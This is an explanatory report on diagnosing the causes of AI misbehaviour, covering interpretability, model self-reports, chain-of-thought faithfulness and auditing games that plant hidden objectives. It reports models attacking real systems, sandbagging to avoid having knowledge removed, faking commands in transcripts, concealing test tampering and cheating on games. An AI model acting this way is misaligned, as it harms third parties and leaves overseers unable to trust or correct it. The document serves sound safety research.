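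Anthropic called these results only weakly suggestive, and inconclusive on their own. NLAs can produce false descriptions, and the lens scores single words, which makes its output hard to interpret. The signs of rationalization also have an innocent explanation. Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have carried on afterward, so the NLA may just have been describing the text. The 19% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the NLA would describe the surroundings as real when a model is actually in a simulation.

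Anthropic had a better comparison for its internal research model. In 210 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target but continued anyway, and the NLA gave a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of them. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the NLA shows signs of rationalization indiscriminately. The innocent explanation still applies, though, because the model had to argue for continuing only in the answers where it continued.

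Overall, Anthropic put more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. It considered the internal tools sensitive to technical details and more open to interpretation. This is a judgment about how mature the methods are. Written reasoning can also mislead, and it had already led Anthropic to accept too readily that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

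A larger limitation is that both tools read activations without changing them. Even if Mythos 5 had hidden doubts, these results can't show whether the doubts affected what it did. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the signal for "real" during replays and counting how often the model attacks. There is some reason to expect that a mild increase would change little, because in the replays with edited evidence, the model attacked about as often when it wrote that its target might be real.

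### Can people read individual neurons?

Whether an internal cause can be described briefly depends partly on whether people can interpret the network's parts. For years, many researchers thought that most individual neurons could not be interpreted. For example, a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to separate these concepts.

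In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped discover such neurons, argued that researchers had misread the evidence. According to a Newsroom America report (2026), Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many odd combinations developed over time. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

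*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, provides stronger tests. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. When the researchers disabled neurons and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions, the simulations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

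Work from Anthropic's fellowship program in November supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

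Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding the models. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting little superposition in the neurons but some in the residual stream that carries information between them. The published results also come from open models, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody knows whether those results apply to companies' unpublished designs.

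Both sides could be right, because an explanation can be far too long to follow even if a person can understand every part of it. Tigges and colleagues found that their model worked almost as well when they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token. In a network with 40 such layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons for a single token, and Mythos 5's transcript ran to more than 1,800 actions. The problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

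A long list may still have a short summary if its members do similar things, as with the eleven voters. Shone and Dunlap found some support for this in how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Nobody has shown that the neurons behind a long, reckless attack would be as easy to summarize.

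### How the act was produced, and why training produced it

If investigators came to understand every step by which Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, they would know whether it represented the package index as real, whether that representation influenced its next command, and which other situations would trigger the same computation. They could also distinguish a model that deletes failing tests out of habit from one that deletes them in pursuit of high scores, which they could not do from a record of the model's rewards.

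Researchers who found the mechanism behind a misbehavior would still not know which data or rewards had produced it. The weights contain no record of individual training updates, and different training can produce much the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whether they had fine-tuned it on insecure code or on bad advice about health or car maintenance. Finding the feature in a model with an unknown training history would not identify the dataset. Other features might narrow the possibilities, since training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

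Internal tools can help with the training question by showing when a mechanism appeared. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. An investigator who sees such a change between two checkpoints knows which stretch of training to search, and can retrain from the earlier checkpoint without the suspected data. The evidence about the cause comes from the retraining, but the feature reduces the work needed to decide what to retrain.

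The search may lead back to pretraining. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. The fine-tuning data may explain why a model started using a mechanism, while the pretraining data may explain why the mechanism existed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of their persona features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A model pretrained without those stories might lack the features, or it might learn much the same ones from villains in the rest of its pretraining data.

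## Plausible explanations that turn out to be wrong

Models often write explanations for their misbehavior, and investigators can read these long before anyone has found a mechanism or searched the training data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) accepted one such explanation, saying that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

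On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its strong claim about what Claude believed. It had inferred this from what Claude said it believed, after a preliminary analysis kept short so that the incidents could be disclosed quickly. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness and doubts that Mythos 5's stated belief was entirely genuine, but it does not claim that the models knowingly lied.

### What the July explanation left out

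The July explanation seemed reasonable because the prompts said there was no internet access and Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. But the same explanation had to account for three models that had given different reasons.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company it found was real. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript at various points and asked, 89% of the time the model answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had authorization to access the system. If it made an honest mistake, it was about permission. Even that is uncertain, because when the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

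Mythos 5 kept writing about a simulation, but other evidence counts against taking this at face value. Separate copies judged 79% of the incident's outputs to be signs of a real system, compared with about 1% of actions for the original model. The difference is very large, even though the 1% probably covers only part of the run. It represents three passages, which would be 1% of roughly 270 actions, and the run had about 1,880.

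The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as evidence that the internet was real piled up. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked about this possibility. Mythos 5 acknowledged it in about 88% of answers soon after committing to publish its package, about 15% by action 250, and near zero when the package went live. The figure jumped to about 40% after the software replaced the earlier record with a summary for the second time. Because the answers changed so much, no single figure can represent what the model believed.

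Two further comparisons tested what influenced the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, too small a gap to mean much. When the researchers described their question as a private note that no operator would read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back its concerns when it talks to people, though it calls the effect small. But calling a question private may also hint that there is something to confess. Asking the same private question during an exercise that really is sealed off would test this. If admissions doubled there too, the original rise would show little about concealment.

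Questioning the model further did not settle the matter. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

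### How well anyone can report their own reasons

People also give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behavior. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, then explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

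Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would influence people in that situation. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' reports of what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on common beliefs about causes and effects. A participant's report can be right, but the participant may have no better evidence for it than an outsider does.

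When a language model is asked about its earlier action, it computes a new answer from the transcript and the question. It can draw on the network's internal states for the earlier text, so the answer may reflect information that an outside reader lacks. But training mostly rewards answers that graders find convincing or appropriate, and graders can rarely check whether a stated motive was the real one.

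Some experiments have compared a model's stated reasons with measured ones. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors and gave it a file revealing that the company's main client used its product to monitor a population. The model disclosed the monitoring in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in 100% of cases, complying with the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Disclosure fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling material from the file, but only to 54% when they stated that investors faced no risk and to 56% when they added an assurance that everything was legal. Ethics therefore had the largest effect of the three, though the model had cited it least often. When the researchers instead asked the model to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which agrees with the experiment, so the accuracy of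 its self-report depended on how they asked for it.

A related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often cheated in a guessing game by opening the file that contained the answer. When asked about this at the end of the same run, it called opening the file legitimate about 80% of the time. It never did so when it was given a transcript of the run to judge from outside.

### Whether the chain of thought reflects what drove the answer

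A model's chain of thought can omit what influenced its answer, although it might seem more trustworthy than a later interview because the model writes it before acting. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

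A model can follow a hint without writing down any reasoning, so it can easily leave the hint out of its chain of thought. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue that reasoning is more revealing when the task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to write down the information it needs. A cyberattack lasting more than a thousand actions is such a task, so we would expect the chain of thought to reveal the plan. We have less reason to expect it to reveal why the model dismissed a warning, because a model can do that without written reasoning.

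Investigators can also measure how much a model's written reasoning affects its behavior. In another experiment, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made a test too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When researchers repeatedly deleted and regenerated the sentences in which R1 reasoned about the note's author, the rate fell to 33.0%. Those sentences were part of the cause, but much of the concealment did not depend on them.

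A model may easily come up with an idea that its chain of thought doesn't mention. In simulated exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran at UK AISI, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested in 2% of its chains of thought. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that the purpose was to test its alignment. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have had it all along without writing it down.

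Investigators still need written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from the model under investigation and that they have no clear way to verify it, but they call it "crucial in enabling us to analyse and understand this incident at all". They drew their hypotheses from it. Without it, they would have had a list of commands and no reason to test whether the model thought the maintainer was a simulated person.

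A model's written reasoning can even reveal that the record of its actions is false. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face found a way to run one command while the transcript showed a different one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The models had not altered their chains of thought. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that the team could see a model write that it was about to fake a command, then a result that did not match the command, then a remark that the trick had worked.

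### Errors that investigators add

People who know how an incident ended read the record differently. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Readers who were told that the British had won, and were asked how likely that had been based on the same account, put it at about 57%. Groups who were told of a different outcome gave that one a higher probability instead. Readers also rated the facts that fitted the outcome they were given as more relevant.

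This error is easy to make with the history of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, only one of which included some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Those test results look like a warning now, but whether they were one at the time depends on how often equally small differences had turned out not to matter.

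Accident investigators guard against hindsight by asking whether another competent person would have acted the same way with the same information. The equivalent for a model's transcript is to check runs that ended well. Suppose that in eight of UK AISI's nine bad runs, and in 30 of the 34 other runs, the model had written that its targets were staged. The remark could not account for the difference, because it would be about as common where nothing went wrong, but it would look like the explanation to someone who read only the bad runs. Graders who do not know how each run ended should do the counting.

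Another error is to stop at the first explanation that fits the known facts. OpenAI had told its models to break into test programs through specified weaknesses and retrieve a secret code from each. The models attacked Hugging Face, hoping that data there would show them how the scoring program worked. They believed that this program would also check how they had obtained the codes, though OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Stealing the answers had seemed the obvious motive, but Wijk and colleagues found that the models had worked out how to generate the codes within hours of starting to communicate with one another, days before the attack.

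The investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. On the second, they picked random messages from the models' improvised message board and checked whether their transcripts included the models that wrote them. They found that they had transcripts from only about 30% of the participants, Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast. The third set covered well over 90% of the board's activity, and almost all of the published analysis is based on it. An explanation based on the first set could have fit every transcript in it and still missed most of what happened.

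The messages also make it easy to attribute human motives to the models, which wrote of "sacrifice" and "the collective" when they agreed to experiments that could ruin their own scores but benefit others. Cotra defends speaking of motives and goals because the models made detailed plans and carried them out, though she also considers their drives alien in many ways. Pretraining on human text would give the models the language of heroism whatever their motives. Her team could not tell whether the models' orders and vetoes had any function or were a kind of play-acting until the third visit, when they traced whole projects and saw that the orders changed what other models did.

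Even so, "sacrifice" may be too strong a word. Many of the volunteers had seen a code obtained by cheating and believed that the scorer would fail them regardless, so they thought they had little to lose. One model with most of its budget left agreed to an experiment after reasoning that its prospects "may be already near zero". Either generosity or indifference to a lost score would explain that choice. The two explanations predict different choices for a model that still expects to pass. The model that had started one line of these experiments backed out of a riskier version when its own turn came, because it judged the likely benefit too small.

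### When the investigator is also a model

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of one draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the model it was reading about. In one case, a model had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the summary and suggested that it might have made the behavior sound too concerning, since the other models on the message board had approved the change.

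GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the models involved. The investigators found no specific sign that it lied in its analysis, but they could not rule it out and doubt that they would have noticed. They still think the work would have been impossible in the time available without it. People would catch some of these errors if they read a random sample of transcripts as well as the passages the model selects. Adding a second model from another developer would help too, although it might also take a transcript's reasoning at face value.

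### An explanation its authors took back

An explanation that has been tested by experiment can still be wrong in these ways. The researchers who studied R1 and the Kimi models also gave R1 a math test with alarming documentation, under which any model that scored above 50% in arithmetic would not be released and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 sometimes failed on purpose, which looks like self-preservation, but its reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. The researchers devised two sets of edits that aimed to clear up the confusion without ordering the model to do well, and deliberate failure almost disappeared. The same edits worked on OpenAI's o3, and the researchers wrote that confusion fully explained the behavior of both models.

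A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. That study had varied the consequences of a high score. Under many prompts, including some that did not mention release, o3 failed on purpose when a high score meant that the developer would withhold it or remove its knowledge. It did not do so to any significant degree when the consequence had nothing to do with the model. Confusion about the user's wishes does not predict that difference.

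The authors said they regretted their wording and that their evidence about o3 was consistent with confusion but "far from conclusive". They stood by their conclusion about R1, whose full reasoning they could read. One of them suspected that the other study's prompts had confused o3 by mentioning release, and said that the same pattern without that wording would be strong evidence that o3 was trying to avoid the consequences. The critic then posted results from prompts that did not mention release, and the author accepted that these results answered the objection.

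The mistake was the word "fully". If removing confusion stops the behavior, confusion was necessary for it, at least in that setting. But some wish to avoid the consequences may also have been necessary, just as a fire needs both a spark and oxygen. The critic added that one can almost always find some combination of edits that makes a misbehavior vanish. The authors replied that they had designed their edits for R1 and tried them on o3 only once, without searching for ones that worked. That is a good defense against the charge that they picked favorable results, but it does not rule out a second cause.

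### Telling an explanation from a story

It helps to write down the rival explanations, and what each predicts, before running an experiment. For example, R1 may have concealed the tampered test because it objected to autonomous weapons, or because it wanted to stay consistent with its earlier copy. If the weapons were the reason, it should not matter who had done the tampering, but concealment fell from 46.9% to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead of the copy. R1 might also have simply trusted its copy's account more. It should then have expressed more doubt about the employee's note, but it questioned the two notes at similar rates, 16.6% for the employee's and 12.2% for the copy's. The remaining explanation, that R1 wanted to stay consistent with its copy, passed both tests.

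An explanation should also predict what happens in situations that weren't used to construct it. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from attacking in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those were the real reasons, removing the obstacles should increase attacks by the first three models much more than by the others. This comparison is easy to run, and it would test both how the models behave and whether their chains of thought give their real reasons.

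Sometimes the experiment that would test an explanation can no longer be run. Cotra thinks the models attacked Hugging Face largely because many of their tasks were impossible, and she doubts the popular view that a hacking exercise had put them in a criminal frame of mind. She cites an impossible biology task in which an OpenAI model also broke out of its test environment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same model other kinds of impossible tasks, but OpenAI has shut down the main model involved and restricted access to it.

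The easiest test is to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the opposite explanation were true, which requires no new runs. In Bayesian terms, evidence *E* favors explanation *A* over *B* by the factor P(*E* | *A*)/P(*E* | *B*), and a factor near 1 means that it favors neither. Suppose a sincerely mistaken model would call its surroundings simulated in 95% of attacks, and a model making excuses would do so in 90%. The factor is 95/90, or about 1.06, so even a thousand pages of such remarks from one run would barely help distinguish the two kinds of model. The edited-evidence replays were more useful because the two explanations predicted different behavior in them.

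Järviniemi and colleagues applied this standard to Mythos 5's own arguments. In 21% of its answers, the model noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 34%, it argued that an exercise must have a reliable way in, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Investigators can make the same mistakes. If they search thousands of pages for signs of scheming, they will find sentences that match, and if they assume a model had a hidden motive, they can read every denial as concealment.

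A model's admission of bias also needs a control. Anthropic told its internal research model that it had accepted signs that it was in a simulation and explained away signs that its situation was real, and asked whether that was biased. Every time, the model conceded at least part of the accusation. A model that had reasoned badly would concede, but so might one that tends to agree with its questioner. Putting the same accusation to a model that had weighed its evidence fairly would show how strongly a concession indicates bias.

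UK AISI's finding that every clearly invalid argument favored a simulated maintainer has a similar weakness. The investigators drew up their list from the models' answers, and Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, so bad arguments for a real maintainer had fewer chances to appear. A stronger test would use a task that the model could finish only if the maintainer were real. If the model is biased toward finishing, its bad arguments should then favor a real maintainer. If they still favor a simulated one, the model has a habit of seeing simulations whether or not that helps it finish.

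## Experiments in which the cause was planted in advance

Nobody can check an explanation of the Mythos 5 incidents against the true cause, because nobody knows it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave for a cause they chose, then giving it to investigators who don't know the cause. They call it a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study. Because the researchers know the cause, they can count how often each method of investigation finds it.

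### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective involving reward models, the networks that developers train to predict how people would rate an answer and then use as graders in RL. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the recipe on an open Llama model. It has three stages:

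1. The model trains on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for movie recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote.
2. Further training rewards answers that exploit most of these biases.
3. The last stage trains the model not to reveal what it is doing.

The experimenters left five biases out of the second stage. In the replication, the finished model exploited those as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. The right diagnosis is therefore that the model does whatever it has learned that reward models score highly.

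*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated Anthropic's original model and three found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team to succeed.

One successful method was to inspect the model's features with a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues also tested ways of getting the model to talk outside its role as an assistant. In one, the investigator writes that an assistant keeps putting chocolate in recipes, adds "The root cause of these behaviors is that", and lets the model finish the sentence. In 11.4% of samples, this revealed something about the reward-model biases. Having the model write the user's next message did so in 1.2%.

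Neither trick worked on the replicated model after the third stage. When asked to complete the sentence about the root cause, the model wrote that the assistant was designed to optimize for user satisfaction. That is a reasonable guess about many chatbots, and an investigator who didn't know the planted cause might have accepted it.

Access to the training data helped in part because Anthropic had trained its sparse autoencoder on data that included the invented documents about the hidden objective. The replication used an ordinary autoencoder and still found one feature that was active when the model exploited a variety of biases. But in the unaltered Llama model, that feature responds mostly to technical subjects such as chemistry. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they could not say whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

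The other way is more direct because anyone who searches the documents can read about the biases in plain English. Anthropic found nothing that explicit in Mythos 5's training records.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, since afterward they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the original model using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to its successes, and its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses.

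Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. More than four should have done better, so either the agents repeated one another's mistakes or the pooling step failed to recognize some right answers. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

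An investigator can miss a planted fault or find one that isn't there. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for both errors. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign models. Using the output of an automated auditor, a researcher correctly classified all five as saboteurs or benign within two hours. The auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehavior, obscured this evidence.

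These sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Results were much worse in a game at UK AISI where one team built models specifically to fool another. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three benign ones.

### Fifty-six altered models

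A single altered model may happen to suit a particular auditing tool. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 such models. Each shows one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted every behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behavior, one more effective than the other.

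An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many openings for the model to continue as plain text, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
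| Many answers whose first words the helper model supplies | 51.6% |
| Reports from a general-purpose automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the success rate on some models, but never as much as the best methods that used only text. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues later matched those methods with a small add-on network that makes a model describe what it has learned (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026). They trained the network on hundreds of other altered models, and an agent using it succeeded in 59% of runs.

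The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups contain the same 14 behaviors.

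Allowing ten guesses is generous, since the agent can make nine wrong diagnoses without penalty. Some tools produced false leads. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then spent time investigating them. The agent also misread good evidence. One model had learned to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the automated tester described this accurately in its reports, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

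A further difficulty for root-cause investigation is that a correct guess in AuditBench identifies a behavior, not its cause. "The model flatters its users" would count as a success, but GPT-4o's users could already see that. OpenAI needed to know which change in training had produced the flattery.

When Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to the replicated model from the auditing game, the model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviors but never mentioned the objective behind them. The add-on also has a high false-alarm rate and tends to report behaviors from its own training set in models that lack them.

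*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for causes. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each depending on one to four of ten listed facts. A model might approve a request only if logging was off, oversight was low and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to cite a false rule that used entirely different facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

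When the model's explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, raised the agent's accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

### Traces of the planting

Altered models can be unrealistically easy to diagnose. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They recorded both models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages and subtracted one from the other. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference decoded to words such as "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as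 good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces. Kocher and colleagues compared the two models' next-token predictions instead of their activations, and could still find the subject when the data contained twice as much ordinary text as planted text. On models with many planted biases, a single pass of their method found words related to more than a third of those biases.

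Both methods need a copy of the model from just before the planting, which someone investigating a frontier model would usually lack.

Planting can also distort results in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. For 80 of the Pando models, they planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The more this improved a model's general abilities, the more its hidden rule tended to show up in one of the interpretability tools. So a tool may do badly on an altered model partly because planting damaged the model.

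The most systematic comparison is *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools they tested included the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new models on the altered models' answers. The new models showed the quirks as often as the originals did, but the oracle's success rate on them fell to 16.3%.

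A success rate from any one set of altered models therefore reflects how those models were made as much as it reflects the tool. Even the effect of adding ordinary data is uncertain. Szablewski and colleagues found that when half of the data was unrelated to the quirk, the oracle did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two, and about the same in four.

### What a fairer test would plant

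The experimenters need a description of the right answer to grade the investigators' guesses, so they plant something they can describe. Every planted cause is therefore single, deliberate and short. The success rates measure how often investigators find such a cause when there is one, not how often real misbehavior has one. Failures are more informative, as Zhong and colleagues argue, because a tool that performs poorly on a simple planted rule is unlikely to work on something messier.

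One improvement is to let the behavior arise as it might in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends giving test models a plausible training history, such as RL that rewards cheating. Another improvement is to spread the cause through the training data. Szablewski and colleagues did this by reproducing an ordinary training stage of the open model OLMo with examples of the quirk mixed into the original data. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to diagnose, and activation oracles succeeded on them only 10.8% of the time. These models are a fairer test of diffuse training data, but all the planted examples still encourage a single quirk that can be described in one sentence.

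A harder test would plant many weak influences of different kinds. Suppose 5% of training runs misbehave without any of ten data sources, and each source adds 5 percentage points, so that 55% misbehave with all ten. Removing one source lowers the rate only to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, an investigator would need about 1,560 runs with the source and 1,560 without it. Detecting the effect of removing all ten at once would take only about ten runs of each kind. With so few runs, an investigator who tested one source at a time would probably rule out all ten.

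Experimenters could also include misbehavior with no describable cause in the data. They could train 50 small models that differ only in their seeds, pick a behavior that only a few of them show, and give one of those few models to the investigators. The right answer would be that training underspecified the behavior and left it to chance. Investigators who confidently blamed a dataset would be making the same kind of error as auditors who flag a benign model.

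Neither test can be graded by comparing a guess with a one-sentence answer, but the experimenters could ask the investigators to predict how often the behavior would appear after particular changes to the training, then retrain the models and check. Researchers already score data attribution methods similarly. An explanation would earn credit if it predicted the results, whether it was short or a long list of small effects that nobody could summarize.

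## Whether a successful fix shows that the diagnosis was right

Developers often have to fix a model before anyone has established why it misbehaved. A successful fix doesn't show that the diagnosis behind it was right, because a remedy can work without touching the cause. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Souly and colleagues added a sentence about scope to GPT-6 Astra's instructions, which prevented most of its attacks but did not change its weights, so whatever the model had learned in training about attacking strangers was still there.

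### How much a success should raise confidence

Suppose a developer thinks a diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong, and expects the fix to work 90% of the time if it is right. Let *q* be the probability that the same fix would work if the diagnosis were wrong. Bayes' theorem gives

P(right | success) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + *q* × 0.5) = 0.9 / (0.9 + *q*).

Suppose a developer is 50% confident in a diagnosis, and the fix has a 90% chance of working if the diagnosis is right and a probability *q* of working if it is wrong. A successful fix raises the developer's confidence to only 60% if *q* is 60%, but to about 82% if *q* is 20%. A failure can be more informative than a success. When *q* is 60%, a failed fix lowers confidence to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%.

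Remedies that improve models in general have a high *q*. Developers want them because they work even when nobody knows the cause, but that also makes their success poor evidence about the cause.

### What different fixes can show

Rolling a model back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, undoes every change in an update. The rollback should work whichever change was responsible, so its success shows only that the cause was somewhere in the update.

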